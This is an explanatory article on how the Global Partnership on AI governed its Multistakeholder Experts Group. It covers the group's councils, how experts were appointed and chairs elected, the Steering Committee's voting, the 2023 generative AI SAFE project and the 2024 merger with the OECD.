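# How the Global Partnership on AI governed its Multistakeholder Experts Group

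## The experts group and the bodies above it

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an initiative through which governments cooperate on the responsible use of artificial intelligence. It was founded on 15 June 2020 by Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. GPAI also had a standing body of outside specialists, the Multistakeholder Experts Group (MEG). In diplomacy, "multistakeholder" means that scientists, companies, trade unions and civil society take part as well as states. By late 2023 the group had 150 experts, according to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023). Of these, 56 per cent came from science, 21 per cent from industry, 8 per cent from civil society, 7 per cent from international organisations, 6 per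 cent from government institutions and 2 per cent from trade unions.

The group worked in this form until mid-2024, when GPAI's Members, by then 29, merged the initiative with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation whose 2019 AI principles GPAI had adopted as its foundation. The merged initiative kept the GPAI name, and about 46 countries and regions were taking part in April 2026, according to *What is GPAI?*, a page by NICT, the Japanese research institute that runs GPAI's Tokyo centre.

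In GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the founders set out to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI". This meant applied projects. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the governing rules that its Members approved in Tokyo on 22 November 2022, allowed experts to assess existing research, develop datasets and tools, and recommend ways of putting the OECD principles to use. The focus was on application "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and national defence was excluded. Membership and participation created no legally binding rights or obligations, so governments could ignore recommendations they disliked.

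Inma Martinez, then chair of the experts, described a typical project to the UN's Internet Governance Forum in October 2023. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023), the project was a web portal where small and medium-sized firms could look up AI tools suited to their problems and find local suppliers. Singapore, France, Germany and Poland were the test sites.

*A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a retrospective from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports that some experts had expected to make policy recommendations, while the United States and some large European governments insisted from the outset that norms were a matter for officials. Brookings blames this confusion for frustration among the experts and "a dearth of useful outputs". The experts reported 18 projects for 2023, which is hard to reconcile with that criticism of their output unless few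 of the projects were useful. There is clearer evidence of their frustration. Joanna Shields, the outgoing chair, asked for better treatment of the experts in her foreword to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* of 2022: "We need to trust them, listen to them".

### From the International Panel to GPAI

GPAI began as a French-Canadian plan for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI). Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron announced the plan on 7 June 2018, during Canada's presidency of the G7, which France took over the next year. They modelled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body in which scientists assess climate research for governments. The mandate that the Prime Minister of Canada published in December 2018 was broader than GPAI's later remit, since the panel was to carry out analysis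 "in order to guide AI policy development". The panel was also to produce its reports "at the request of its members", so governments would have commissioned the work from the start.

IPAI's *Organizational fact sheet*, a draft for discussion, already contains most of GPAI's later structure. A yearly high-level meeting would give strategic direction. A Steering Committee of states, industry, scientists and civil society would meet two or three times a year and oversee the panel together with the participating countries. Below the committee would be working groups, a secretariat for administration, and an annual conference of experts called the "Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary". The Government of Canada's press release of 16 May 2019, *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use*, contains the same elements.

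Under the draft, the experts would carry out the panel's work plan, and governments would "commit to consider and advance the observations and conclusions of IPAI". Ministers had weaker obligations under the 2022 rules. They were to welcome and discuss the experts' annual report, and could issue recommendations based on it when they thought this appropriate.

In August 2019, while the plan was still under negotiation, the *Nature* editorial *International AI ethics panel must be independent* asked that the group be "supported and shielded from undue influence". Two months later, Macron announced that a centre in Paris, another in Montreal and a secretariat at the OECD would support it, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*.

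The United States was the last G7 country to agree to join. Science|Business reported at the launch that American officials had feared the group would set rigid standards and hamper AI development. They dropped their opposition in May 2020, having grown more wary of a world shaped by China's view of the technology. Brookings attributes the change of name to American membership, because the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel. But Simonite (2020), in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, reported the new name on 6 January, four months before Washington agreed to join, so membership itself came too late to explain the change. American objections during the negotiations may still have prompted it.

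### The bodies and their tasks

GPAI's first Terms of Reference, from 2020, are no longer available at the web address where GPAI posted them, so this account of the early rules relies on GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (November 2021 version). The table follows the rules of November 2022.

| Body | Who sat in it | How often it met |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial Council | Ministers or deputy ministers of all Members | Once a year, unless Members decided otherwise |
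| Executive Council | Officials of all Members | Three times a year, plus any meetings the Lead Chair called |
| Steering Committee | Six government representatives and six experts | Twice a year, or as the committee decided |
| Experts group (MEG) | All appointed experts | At least once a year, at the GPAI summit |
| Four working groups | Experts assigned by the Steering Committee | Whenever the co-chairs called a meeting |
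| Secretariat | Staff at the OECD in Paris | Permanent office |
| Expert Support Centres | Staff in Montreal, Paris and later Tokyo | Permanent offices |

The Ministerial Council made the highest-level decisions. It admitted new Members and approved the creation of support centres and the themes on which the experts would work. The Council usually met once a year but could meet more often. Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council* (2024) records a session in New Delhi on 3 July 2024, about seven months after the December summit in the same city.

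The officials of the Executive Council, one level down, held most of the powers that affected the experts' daily work. They appointed the experts, approved the annual Work Plan of projects, and created or closed working groups. They also approved GPAI's budget and gave direction to the Secretariat and the support centres. This second format of the Council seems to have been introduced later. The organisation chart in GPAI's *General Introduction* (2020) shows a single "GPAI Council", and the 2021 FAQ mentions only a Council of ministers or deputy ministers. Under the 2022 rules, decisions in either format normally needed a two-thirds majority, but Members voted only if at least one of them objected to a proposal.

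The Steering Committee was the only body where governments and experts made decisions together. It drafted a Work Plan from the working groups' project ideas and sent it up to the Executive Council. The Council's Lead Chair and the chair of the experts group co-chaired the committee.

The experts group included every appointed expert and elected its own chair. It proposed themes for the coming year, reviewed the working groups' outputs before they went to the Council, and wrote an annual report. GPAI members could observe its summit meeting. The work was voluntary. According to the 2021 FAQ, experts could expect to spend six to eight hours a month on it and had to cover their own travel, though they could ask their country or organisation for the money.

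Projects took place in four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The founding governments chose these themes and named them in their joint statement, when, according to Science|Business, the full list of experts was still being finalised. The founders also asked for work on the response to COVID-19, which a subgroup of the responsible AI group took on. The experts had more say within each theme, since each working group proposed its own projects and selected its own co-chairs. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian deep learning pioneer, was to co-chair the group on responsible AI.

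The OECD hosted the Secretariat, which served the Council and the Steering Committee. According to GPAI (2024), the OECD's hosting agreement with Canada and France was extended to 30 June 2024.

The experts had separate staff in the Expert Support Centres, called Centres of Expertise before 2022. According to GPAI's description of its early structure, Montreal's centre, CEIMIA, supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and the centre at Inria, the French national institute for digital research, supported the other two. A third centre, at NICT in Tokyo, was still a proposal in October 2023.

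### The three Council chairs

Three Members led the Council at any one time. Each year the Council elected one new country, which served a year as Incoming Support Chair, a year as Lead Chair and a year as Outgoing Support Chair. In the 2022 vote, India won more than two-thirds of first preferences, ahead of Canada and the United States, ETV Bharat reported. Japan led in 2023, with France outgoing and India incoming. India led in 2024, with Japan outgoing and Serbia incoming, according to GPAI's *Community* page.

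The Lead Chair ran the Council's meetings, normally hosted the annual summit and was the Members' main public spokesperson. Yoichi Iida, a Japanese official who co-chaired the Steering Committee, said at the 2023 forum that the role passed to the next country on the first day of the summit, so a country began its year as Lead Chair by hosting. Japan took over from France this way in Tokyo in November 2022.

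The chairs also helped set the experts' agenda. Under the 2022 rules, the Incoming Support Chair drafted the following year's themes after consulting the other two chairs and drawing on the experts' proposals. The Executive Council then finalized the draft, and the ministers approved it. A country's priority could become one of the experts' priorities through this process. Iida said that Japan had added "AI for resilient society" to GPAI's priority topics, and "Resilient Society" is the first priority listed in the experts' 2023 report.

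### Four questions about independence

*Nature* had asked for the experts to be supported and shielded. GPAI provided support. Canada promised up to C$15 million over five years, and two centres worked for the experts from the beginning. The shielding was uneven. Under the 2022 rules, experts took part as individuals, declared that they had no conflict of interest and received no pay from GPAI. Those provisions protect mainly against influence from an expert's employer or a company with money at stake. The protection against governments was a disclaimer on each output identifying whose views it contained, but the same governments appointed the experts and approved their projects. Martinez told the 2023 forum that the experts "serve at the pleasure of the members", and added that the members left them the flexibility to propose approaches.

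Whether such an arrangement counts as independent depends on which part of it one examines. The same issue arose more recently at the United Nations, which established a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that states readily agreed to protect the panel from technology companies but disagreed about protecting it from governments. Developing countries wanted a limited channel for official guidance and a greater say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any such channel. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, raise separate doubts about the panel's appointments, its control over its agenda, possible government filtering of its reports, and its funding and secretariat. The climate panel's independence varies greatly between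 tasks. Governments help define the questions and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, but scientists assess the evidence and draft the reports.

For GPAI, the matter depends on four separate questions: who picked the experts, who set their topics, who approved their findings, and who funded and staffed the work. The appointment rules answer only the first, because a government may nominate a scientist and then not interfere. The formal procedure doesn't fully show who set the topics. In early 2023, Martinez turned the group towards generative AI at the request of the United States, which led to a meeting of experts and Members on 15 May. The experts' own report attributes the speed of the response to her direct relationship with one Member. A right to comment on draft findings is much weaker than a right to block them. Funding and staff can matter even if nobody alters a report,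 because a project that no government or institute will support may never produce one.

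## How experts were appointed and chairs elected

Under the rules of November 2022, each Member could nominate up to three GPAI experts, and people could also apply on their own behalf. GPAI's Terms of Reference call these applicants "self-nominated". The experts group had no power to choose its own members; governments decided on the individual applications, as they did on each other's nominees.

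### The steps of an appointment

Individual applicants had to send the Secretariat a CV and a statement of interest that gave their reasons for joining and confirmed their support for the OECD's AI principles. The *Guide to fill this application form*, which accompanied the online form from CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, limited the statement to 500 words and also asked for evidence of impact. Applicants could add a reference letter. The Terms of Reference do not require these documents for a Member's nominees, so each government could choose its candidates however it liked.

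The Steering Committee, where experts held half the seats, then recommended candidates to the Executive Council, which made the appointments. Under the Council's usual voting rule, a contested candidate needed 20 votes if all 29 Members took part.

Appointments lasted three years, and the Council could renew them any number of times. If an expert's term ended during a project without renewal, the Steering Committee could keep the expert on until the project ended. The committee considered experts' stated interests when assigning them to working groups.

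Experts did not have to be nationals of a Member. The 2023 list includes people from Colombia, Kenya and Egypt, none of which had joined GPAI. Working groups could also invite outside specialists to meetings, without asking the Council, to fill a gap in expertise. This was the closest the experts came to choosing their colleagues, but the guests did not become GPAI experts.

### From Member nominees to open applications

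At first, individuals could not apply to join. An early page on GPAI's website mentions only experts whom Members had nominated, for renewable terms of one to two years. The first 15 self-nominated experts joined in 2021, when the term was three years. According to GPAI's FAQ of November 2021, the support centres in Montreal and Paris ran a competition, the Steering Committee selected the winners and the Council approved them. Candidates had to show "a track-record of excellence". GPAI planned a second, 45-day call for May 2022.

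The same FAQ put the whole group, including these fifteen people, at 100 to 150 experts, so governments had chosen at least 85 per cent of the group at that point.

The 2022 rules probably reduced the number of experts governments could nominate. GPAI's 2022 annual report, published when there were 25 Members, lists about 180 experts, with Slovenia after nine of the names and India after thirteen. If every Member had kept to three nominations, governments would have nominated at most 75 of these experts, and about 105 would have had to join by another route. That is seven times the number of self-nominated experts admitted in 2021. A few experts are listed as UNESCO's choices and others may have come through the 2022 call, but these are unlikely to account for all 105. Most likely, some governments had been nominating far more than three people each.

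### The cap and the share of each route

The new rules also capped the whole group at six experts per Member. Since each Member could nominate three, Member nominees could fill exactly half the places at most, whatever the size of GPAI. For 29 Members the sums are:

- maximum number of experts: 6 × 29 = 174
- maximum number of Member nominees: 3 × 29 = 87

The group had about 180 experts in 2022, which was over this limit. It had shrunk to 150 by late 2023, and CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025) gives a total of about 150 for 31 March 2024.

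Member nominees could fill at most half the places, but individual applicants had no guaranteed minimum. The Executive Council and the Steering Committee were to "work to ensure" a balance between the two routes, a weak obligation, and the Council could leave places empty. In 2023 the group had 150 experts, 24 below its cap. If every Member had used all three nominations, 87 of the experts (58 per cent) would have been Member nominees and 63 (42 per cent) self-nominated.

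The actual split is unknown. In its 2023 report, GPAI broke the group down by sector and gender but not by appointment route. Governments may have left some nominations unused, which would raise the share of applicants. But experts nominated before the limit of three took effect may still have been serving out their terms, which would lower that share.

### Who the experts were

The Terms of Reference asked for balance between science, industry, trade unions, civil society and international organisations, and for diversity in nationality and gender. The percentages that GPAI published for 2023 correspond to roughly these numbers of people:

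| Sector | Share of the 150 experts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 56% | 84 |
| Industry | 21% | 31 or 32 |
| Civil society | 8% | 12 |
| International organisations | 7% | 10 or 11 |
| Government institutions | 6% | 9 |
| Trade unions | 2% | 3 |

The group was far from balanced, with 28 scientists for every trade unionist. Women made up 33 per cent, about 50 people. In their report, the experts acknowledged this shortfall and the need for more countries, especially poorer ones. Civil society had been thinly represented from the start. At the launch, AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated decision-making, described itself as one of the "very few" civil society organisations in GPAI.

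The nomination rules made this hard to correct. Each government chose its candidates separately, and none had to include a trade unionist or a woman among its three. The Steering Committee and the Council could compensate mainly through the individual applicants they accepted. The lack of pay may have added to the problem, since a university can probably spare 72 to 96 hours a year more easily than a small charity can.

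### Personal capacity in practice

Although experts were not supposed to represent any organisation or country, GPAI printed a country after nearly every name in its 2022 list. In some cases this was the country whose government had nominated the expert, not the one where the expert worked. Manuel Cebrian, for example, led a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, but he is listed as "Spain". The Spanish government had nominated him, according to the institute's announcement, *Manuel Cebrian appointed to "Future of Work" working group*. Paul Suetens of KU Leuven is listed as "Belgium / European Union nominee".

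These labels are only weak evidence that experts did not serve in a personal capacity. Membership lists for international committees commonly give countries, and a researcher in Berlin nominated by Spain did not necessarily take instructions from the Spanish government. The way some organisations described the seats is slightly stronger evidence. AlgorithmWatch announced that it had itself been appointed, and its director, Matthias Spielkamp, spoke of how "we will use our membership". CEIMIA counted 14 Canadian experts "appointed or elected" since GPAI began, and listed this among its results in promoting expertise from Quebec and Canada.

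Some of the group's experts were serving government officials. The 2022 list includes Yuval Roitman of Israel's justice ministry, Katarzyna Nosalska of the Polish prime minister's chancellery and Salma Jalife Villalón of Mexico's communications and transport ministry. A year later, Roitman and Nosalska were still in the group, alongside officials from Senegal's digital economy ministry and the Serbian prime minister's office.

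The rules allowed government officials to serve as experts, since they named the public sector among the fields from which experts could come. Officials may also know more than academics about how governments buy or use AI. But a ministry employee who helps to write advice for governments still works for one of the governments receiving it, even under a clause saying that experts serve in a personal capacity. If that government was a GPAI Member, it also sat on the Council that appointed the experts.

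The nine officials were too few to win a vote on their own in the full group of 150, and the four working groups made decisions by a two-thirds majority. Officials could still have had more influence in a small project team. Most experts, though, could credibly claim to serve in a personal capacity, because they worked at universities, research institutes or companies that had no seat on the Council.

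### Conflicts of interest and exclusion

Experts declared that they had no conflict of interest and agreed to avoid "any actual, apparent or potential" conflict. If one arose later, they had to withdraw from the affected work or decision. The Secretariat and the support centres were responsible for ensuring that experts met these requirements, and the Executive Council could set up a committee to hear complaints.

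The Terms of Reference required experts to withdraw from decisions "where self-interest is involved". This wording fits experts with commercial ties, such as the 2023 group's employees of IBM, LinkedIn and OpenAI, companies that could gain or lose from recommendations about AI. It fits officials less well, because a civil servant who defends a minister's position may have nothing to gain personally.

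GPAI did not pay the experts, so it could not use money to reward helpful ones or punish difficult ones. The experts still depended on their employers for a salary, whether a university, a company or a ministry.

The Executive Council could exclude an expert only for a conflict of interest or for conduct contrary to the OECD's AI principles. One government could not remove an expert alone, because an objection from any other Member would have led to a vote requiring two-thirds support.

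The procedure gave experts much less protection than Members. Before GPAI could expel a Member, it had to notify the country in writing, invite a response and prepare a report, and ministers then had to agree by a two-thirds majority. The Terms of Reference gave experts no right to be notified, to reply or to appeal. Officials on the Executive Council could decide that an expert would "no longer be invited to participate". The Council could also let an expert's three-year term expire, which required no finding of misconduct.

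### Electing the chair of the experts

The experts elected their own chair each year by majority vote, and the Council had no power to confirm or reject the result. A chair could be re-elected twice, for a maximum of three years in a row. The support centres ran the election. The chair also co-chaired the Steering Committee, which recommended new experts.

Candidates for chair had to come from science, industry, civil society, trade unions or international organisations. This excluded the public sector, so the roughly nine government experts in 2023 could vote but not stand. The rule was a safeguard against a serving official leading the experts in their dealings with governments.

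People who had previously worked in government could serve as experts. Joanna Shields, who chaired the group for two years until late 2022, had been the United Kingdom's first Minister for Internet Safety and Security. GPAI's *Baroness Joanna Shields* records that she became a life peer, an appointed member of the upper house of Parliament, in 2014. While chair, she was chief executive of BenevolentAI, a company that uses machine learning to find new medicines, and she would have counted as an industry expert under the 2022 rules. She had entered GPAI as the United Kingdom's nominee for work on AI and COVID-19.

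Her successor, Inma Martinez, was a technology entrepreneur and an adviser to governments and companies who had been an expert since 2021. She too was a Member's nominee. In her introduction to the 2023 report, Martinez wrote that she had been confirmed for one more year as a "Member-Nominated Expert" and as chair "by acclamation". Acclamation normally means approving a candidate without counting votes, often because nobody else is standing. The yearly vote in the rules could therefore be a formality when a sitting chair wanted to continue.

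Her wording does not seem to fit the 2022 rules. Experts served for three years under those rules, so only her position as chair should have needed confirmation each year. She may have been on an older, shorter term, or may have described the two positions as if they had the same term.

Governments nominated both Shields and Martinez to the group, and the experts then elected them as chair. Self-nominated experts could also stand for chair. Two cases are too few to show that Member nominees had an advantage, especially as only 15 experts were self-nominated at the end of 2021.

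### Choosing the working-group co-chairs

Any expert in a working group could stand for co-chair, including those from the public sector, who could not chair the whole Experts Group. Candidates needed a simple majority of the working group to win. Co-chairs were unpaid, served for one year and could be re-elected twice. They could stay longer if no other expert in their working group was willing or able to take over.

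Terms were longer before these rules. On 27 January 2022, Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, announced that Catherine Régis, one of its researchers and a law professor at the University of Montréal, would co-chair the group on responsible AI. Her term was to run until 2024, according to Mila's *Catherine Régis coprésidera les travaux du Groupe de travail sur l'IA responsable* (2022). Under the later rules, she would have needed to win a vote every year to stay that long. Her co-chair was Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor of robotics and AI ethics at Sorbonne University, and both still held the post in late 2023.

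The other groups had similar continuity. Seven of the eight co-chairs in GPAI's 2022 list held the same posts a year later. In the group on the future of work, Lucía Velasco of the European University Institute replaced Uday Desai of the Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad, who remained in the group as an ordinary expert.

The group on innovation and commercialisation had changed co-chairs earlier. Its first co-chairs included the French AI specialist Françoise Soulié-Fogelman and Jean-François Gagné of the Canadian company Element AI, who together wrote *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on innovation*. By 2022 Laurence Liew, the director of AI Singapore, had replaced Gagné. The group therefore had a French and a Canadian co-chair at first, as did the group on responsible AI in 2022 and 2023. This may reflect the influence of France and Canada, which originated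 GPAI, but it could equally reflect the number of active French and Canadian experts. The other two groups did not follow this pattern in 2022, when their co-chairs came from the United Kingdom, Slovenia, Germany and India.

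## The Steering Committee and a project's path to the Council

The working groups could propose a project but not start one. Each proposal went to the Steering Committee, which included both governments and experts, and then to the Executive Council, where only governments had a vote. Under GPAI's 2022 rules, the committee's role was to bring the experts' views into the Council's decisions and the governments' views into decisions about how the experts group worked.

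### Seats and votes

The committee originally had five government representatives and six from outside government, according to the November 2021 FAQ by GPAI (2021). The 2022 rules added a sixth government seat, which made the two sides equal:

- **Governments:** the three Council chairs, two further Members, and one emerging or developing country. The Executive Council appointed the last three.
- **Experts:** the chair of the experts group, and one expert each from science, industry, civil society, trade unions and international organisations.

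The elected chair of the experts group automatically had a seat on the committee. The support centres ran a separate election for the other five expert seats. It is unclear from the rules who could vote in it, but the winners had to represent the views of all GPAI experts, which suggests that the whole group voted. Public-sector experts had no reserved seat.

The group's roughly 84 scientists therefore had one reserved seat, as did its three trade unionists. This gave the smaller sectors a larger share of the committee than of the group. It also made their seats harder to fill, since a seat stayed empty if too few people stood for it. The trade union seat, with only three possible candidates, was the most likely to stay empty.

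The Council's Lead Chair and the chair of the experts group co-chaired the committee. In 2023 the Lead Chair was Yoichi Iida and the chair of the experts group was Inma Martinez. GPAI's *Yoichi Iida* describes Iida as a deputy director-general at Japan's communications ministry. The committee could also meet in an extended format, where all Members and working-group co-chairs could attend and comment, but it could not take decisions at those meetings.

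As in the Council, decisions in the Steering Committee needed a two-thirds majority, and the committee voted only if someone objected. When it decided in writing, participants normally had two weeks to object, and silence counted as consent.

If every seat was filled and everyone voted, a contested proposal needed eight votes under either composition, because two-thirds of twelve is eight and two-thirds of eleven rounds up to eight. Neither the governments nor the experts had eight seats, so neither side could pass a proposal alone, but either could block one. The sixth government seat helped governments slightly by reducing the number of expert votes they needed from three to two. The experts needed two government votes both before and after the change.

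Empty seats could upset this balance. The rules don't specify whether the two-thirds requirement applied to all seats or only to votes cast. The table is based on the assumption that it applied to votes cast.

| Government votes | Expert votes | Votes needed | Expert votes that a united government side needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

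On that reading, the experts lost their power to block a decision once three of their six seats were empty or their holders absent.

The only vacancy visible in GPAI's documents seems to have been a government seat. A June 2024 note on the merger with the OECD (GPAI, 2024) lists only five governments on the committee: India, Japan, Serbia, the United Kingdom and the United States. India, Japan and Serbia were the Council's three chairs. The United Kingdom and the United States must have held the two ordinary appointed seats, since neither is an emerging or developing country. The vacant seat was therefore probably the one reserved for such a country, most likely because no eligible Member stood, though the note contains no explanation.

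It is also possible that GPAI never filled the sixth seat. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, a profile that lists later Members such as Senegal and Serbia, still gives the committee five government members and six others, though that figure may have been carried over from an older text.

### From a theme to an approved project

The process began with setting themes. In 2021, the Council and the Steering Committee directed the working groups' topics, with input from the experts. Under the 2022 rules, the incoming Council chair drafted the themes and ministers approved them.

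The ideas that ministers approved did not always come from governments. GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), adopted in New Delhi on 13 December, made sustainable agriculture a "new thematic priority". But the experts had already been working on AI for small farms since at least 2022, when they began compiling a library of success stories and suppliers for the sector.

The working groups then proposed projects within the themes. The Steering Committee wrote guidance for them, in consultation with the Executive Council. According to the 2022 annual report by GPAI's experts, the committee and the Council chose projects for that year that were practical, fitted GPAI's mandate and principles, and responded to the Council's priorities. They also looked for projects that were collaborative, could grow, and offered a chance to finish work already under way.

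The Steering Committee assembled the yearly Work Plan from these proposals. It could change a project without the consent of the working group that had proposed it, but it had to consult the group. The committee then sent the plan to the Executive Council for approval.

This process took most of a year. The working groups began looking for 2023 projects in January 2022, chose eight new ones and nine continuing ones, and submitted them to the Council in Tokyo that November. Continuing projects went back into the plan each year, which gave governments a chance to drop them.

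### From a draft to the Council

Once the Council had approved a project, the working group chose at least three experts to lead it. If all the leads agreed, the group could bring in outside people and organisations. The support centres had to tell the Executive Council and the Steering Committee in advance about any collaboration that involved outside money or other significant support, and it could not go ahead if a single Member government objected.

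Governments could not veto the experts' findings. The working groups sent working drafts or progress reports to the Steering Committee and the Executive Council "for consultation and comments", and held workshops for interested Members. The rules did not require the experts to accept comments or explain why they rejected them. The rules also did not require anyone to publish the comments, so an outsider reading a finished report cannot tell whether a government's comment changed it.

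Every project lead had to approve the final text, so any one of them could stop a report. No government could do so at this stage. The report had to name all the experts who had approved it and describe any contributions from outsiders. It was the "sole responsibility" of the working group's experts.

The full experts group reviewed the output before it went to the Council. It also wrote the annual report, through an editorial committee made up of its chair, the other experts on the Steering Committee and the working-group co-chairs. Under the rules, the writers were asked to consider Members' interests. Ministers then discussed the report and the working groups' outputs, but did not have to approve the findings.

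The 2022 and 2023 annual reports both carry a disclaimer saying that they reflect the experts' personal opinions and not necessarily those of GPAI, its Members or the experts' employers. This protected the experts, because a government that disliked a conclusion had no need to dispute the wording. It also protected governments, which could let a report appear under GPAI's name without committing themselves to anything in it.

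Governments therefore had firm control over what the experts studied but little over what they concluded. Through the Executive Council, they also set the branding and communications policy for all GPAI outputs, "taking into account reputational risk". This did not let them edit reports, but a strict policy could have affected how prominently GPAI presented an awkward one.

### Generative AI in 2023

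The Council approved the new rules at the Tokyo summit, which also took up the 2023 Work Plan. Eight days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which became the hardest test of the yearly cycle.

The experts warned in their 2022 report that the large "foundational models" behind generative AI were opaque and hard to control, and could be used for disinformation campaigns and fraud. But none of the projects they proposed for 2023 had generative AI in its title, and the ordinary procedure offered no new opportunity to add projects until the end of that year.

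The request from the United States bypassed this. According to the 2023 annual report by GPAI's experts, Martinez called together the support centres and the working-group co-chairs in January 2023 and proposed a "town hall", an open meeting modelled on those that start-ups hold. At the town hall on 15 May, members asked about gaps in existing regulation, copyright, personal data, and who should be liable when a system causes harm. The experts recommended giving scientists and developers access to the resources they need to build AI outside the large companies.

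A few days later, G7 leaders at the Hiroshima summit called on GPAI to carry out practical projects on generative AI. The experts proposed Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE), the first GPAI project to span all four working groups. Its dedicated team would cover whatever the groups had left out and answer individual Members' questions. The experts put SAFE at the top of a draft 2024 Work Plan of 25 projects, 12 of them new, and marked it as subject to the Council's approval in New Delhi.

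The Council gave that approval in December 2023, but not in the ministers' declaration, which does not mention SAFE. In the declaration, ministers spoke only in general terms of GPAI's "pivotal role" in dealing with generative AI through applied projects. The decision was in the Work Plan. GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *SAFE Project* records that the plan adopted at the summit named SAFE as a new project with three steps:

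1. map the organisations and companies working on AI safety;
2. assess their solutions and coordinate with them;
3. present solutions to GPAI's Members and international partners.

Under the rules, the officials of the Executive Council were responsible for approving Work Plans. Despite its unusual start, SAFE therefore seems to have gone through the normal process, as one item in a Work Plan.

Work did not begin immediately after approval, because the Tokyo centre that was to support the project was only established in July 2024. Martinez and another expert, Cyrus Hodes, then became the project's leads. The 2022 rules required three leads, but the merger with the OECD had by then overtaken those rules. The centre invited about 400 GPAI and OECD experts to apply and selected 18, who held their first full meeting in October 2024.

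One of the resulting reports, *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025), reviewed how governments' AI safety institutes and developers test generative models. It is dated June 2025, and the OECD put up its page for the report, *GPAI SAFE project report* (2025), on 2 September. By then, more than two and a half years had passed since the American request. Arranging the town hall had taken about four months, and just over half of the total time fell between the town hall and the project team's first meeting.

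The report's disclaimer is more direct than the older ones. According to the disclaimer, the work "was not subject to approval by GPAI and OECD members" because the experts had planned it before the merger, and it should not be taken as the members' position. The OECD's archive page *GPAI expert reports from the Working Group on the Future of Work* has the same notice. The Tokyo centre had written earlier that the SAFE reports were going through "the necessary approval processes within the OECD and GPAI". Both statements can be true if those processes were administrative clearance rather than a decision by the Members on the content.

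### The experts' complaint

The experts' main complaint in these years was that governments took too little interest in their work, not that governments interfered with it. The 2022 annual report makes twelve recommendations to Members under one "overarching" priority, strengthening the connection between experts and governments. The first was that each Member consider adopting a project from the 2023 Work Plan, by joining its steering group or helping to put its results into use. Joanna Shields's appeal to trust and listen to the experts came in the foreword to the same report.

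The experts supported this with four examples of good cooperation, which involved only two of GPAI's 25 Members at the time. Three were with British government bodies, on data institutions, data justice and data for cutting carbon emissions. The fourth was with a Singaporean agency, on technologies that protect privacy. Other governments were contributing in less visible ways, and the report mentions several that had promised money for a climate project, but the experts plainly wanted more of them to take part.

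Ministers responded in Tokyo by urging Members "to work closely with GPAI experts", according to the text of their declaration published by the French AI magazine ActuIA. The revised rules also required the Secretariat to set up a platform for Members and experts to communicate.

Besides the town hall, the experts and support centres organised a two-day Innovation Workshop in Montreal in September 2023, where officials and experts designed projects together. The 80 participants came from 18 countries and proposed 44 initiatives. At least 11 of the 29 Members sent nobody. Participants gave the event an average mark of nine out of ten, although people who travel to a workshop are likely to be well disposed towards it. The organisers cancelled a session on climate change, one of the four priorities the Members had set, because too few people were interested.

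Five of the workshop's ideas went into the draft Work Plan for 2024, among them an audit of how AI developers comply with safety codes. All five needed money beyond the basic project budget, so each was waiting for a government to sponsor it. The Steering Committee and the Executive Council had agreed on a faster approval procedure for such projects. This dealt with the complaint about neglect, but a project that starts when one government chooses to sponsor it depends more on that government than a project that the working groups propose and the Council approves as part of a list.

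In New Delhi, ministers promised to adopt "relevant projects" in line with each country's priorities. They also praised the Montreal workshop and credited it to India, the Secretariat, the support centres and the Executive Council. A month earlier, Martinez had given a different account, saying that the workshop took place because the experts and the support centres "fought hard for it", after CEIMIA had proposed the idea in previous years without success.

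Governments' view of the relationship can be seen only indirectly. When the Executive Council chose to pursue a merger with the OECD in March 2024, it listed easier engagement with experts among four priorities for the new arrangement, which suggests that the measures of 2023 had not solved the problem. Martinez claimed some success, writing that parts of the experts' work on generative AI had reached the US Congress and the European Commission and had entered "Executive Orders and AI directives", but she did not name any of these orders or directives.

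The Brookings retrospective traces the experts' frustration to a different cause, the dispute over whether they could recommend policy at all. The 2022 report lends this some support. One of its twelve recommendations was that Members consider a formal framework for regulating AI or guidelines for industry, which is close to the policy work that the rules steered GPAI away from. More meetings could not settle whether the experts were supposed to give such advice, though they could make officials better informed about it.

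When the SAFE experts met in October 2024, they were again concerned about the gap between the rapid development of AI safety and what policymakers knew about it (GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center, 2024). They also asked for better communication with the national AI safety institutes. Secretary General Harayama replied that cooperation had begun, but that the institutes were coordinating among themselves before turning to outside partners such as GPAI.

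## The secretariat, the support centres and the 2024 merger

GPAI had two sets of staff. The Secretariat at the OECD in Paris worked for the Council and the Steering Committee, and the Expert Support Centres worked for the experts. Since the 2024 merger, the Secretariat has drafted GPAI's official reports, and the centres have run separate projects.

### What each office could do

The Secretariat planned the meetings of the Council and the Steering Committee and wrote their papers and minutes. It also ran the elections for the incoming Council chair and the committee's three appointed government seats. Under GPAI's 2022 rules, it coordinated administrative matters across the partnership, but not "any technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work.

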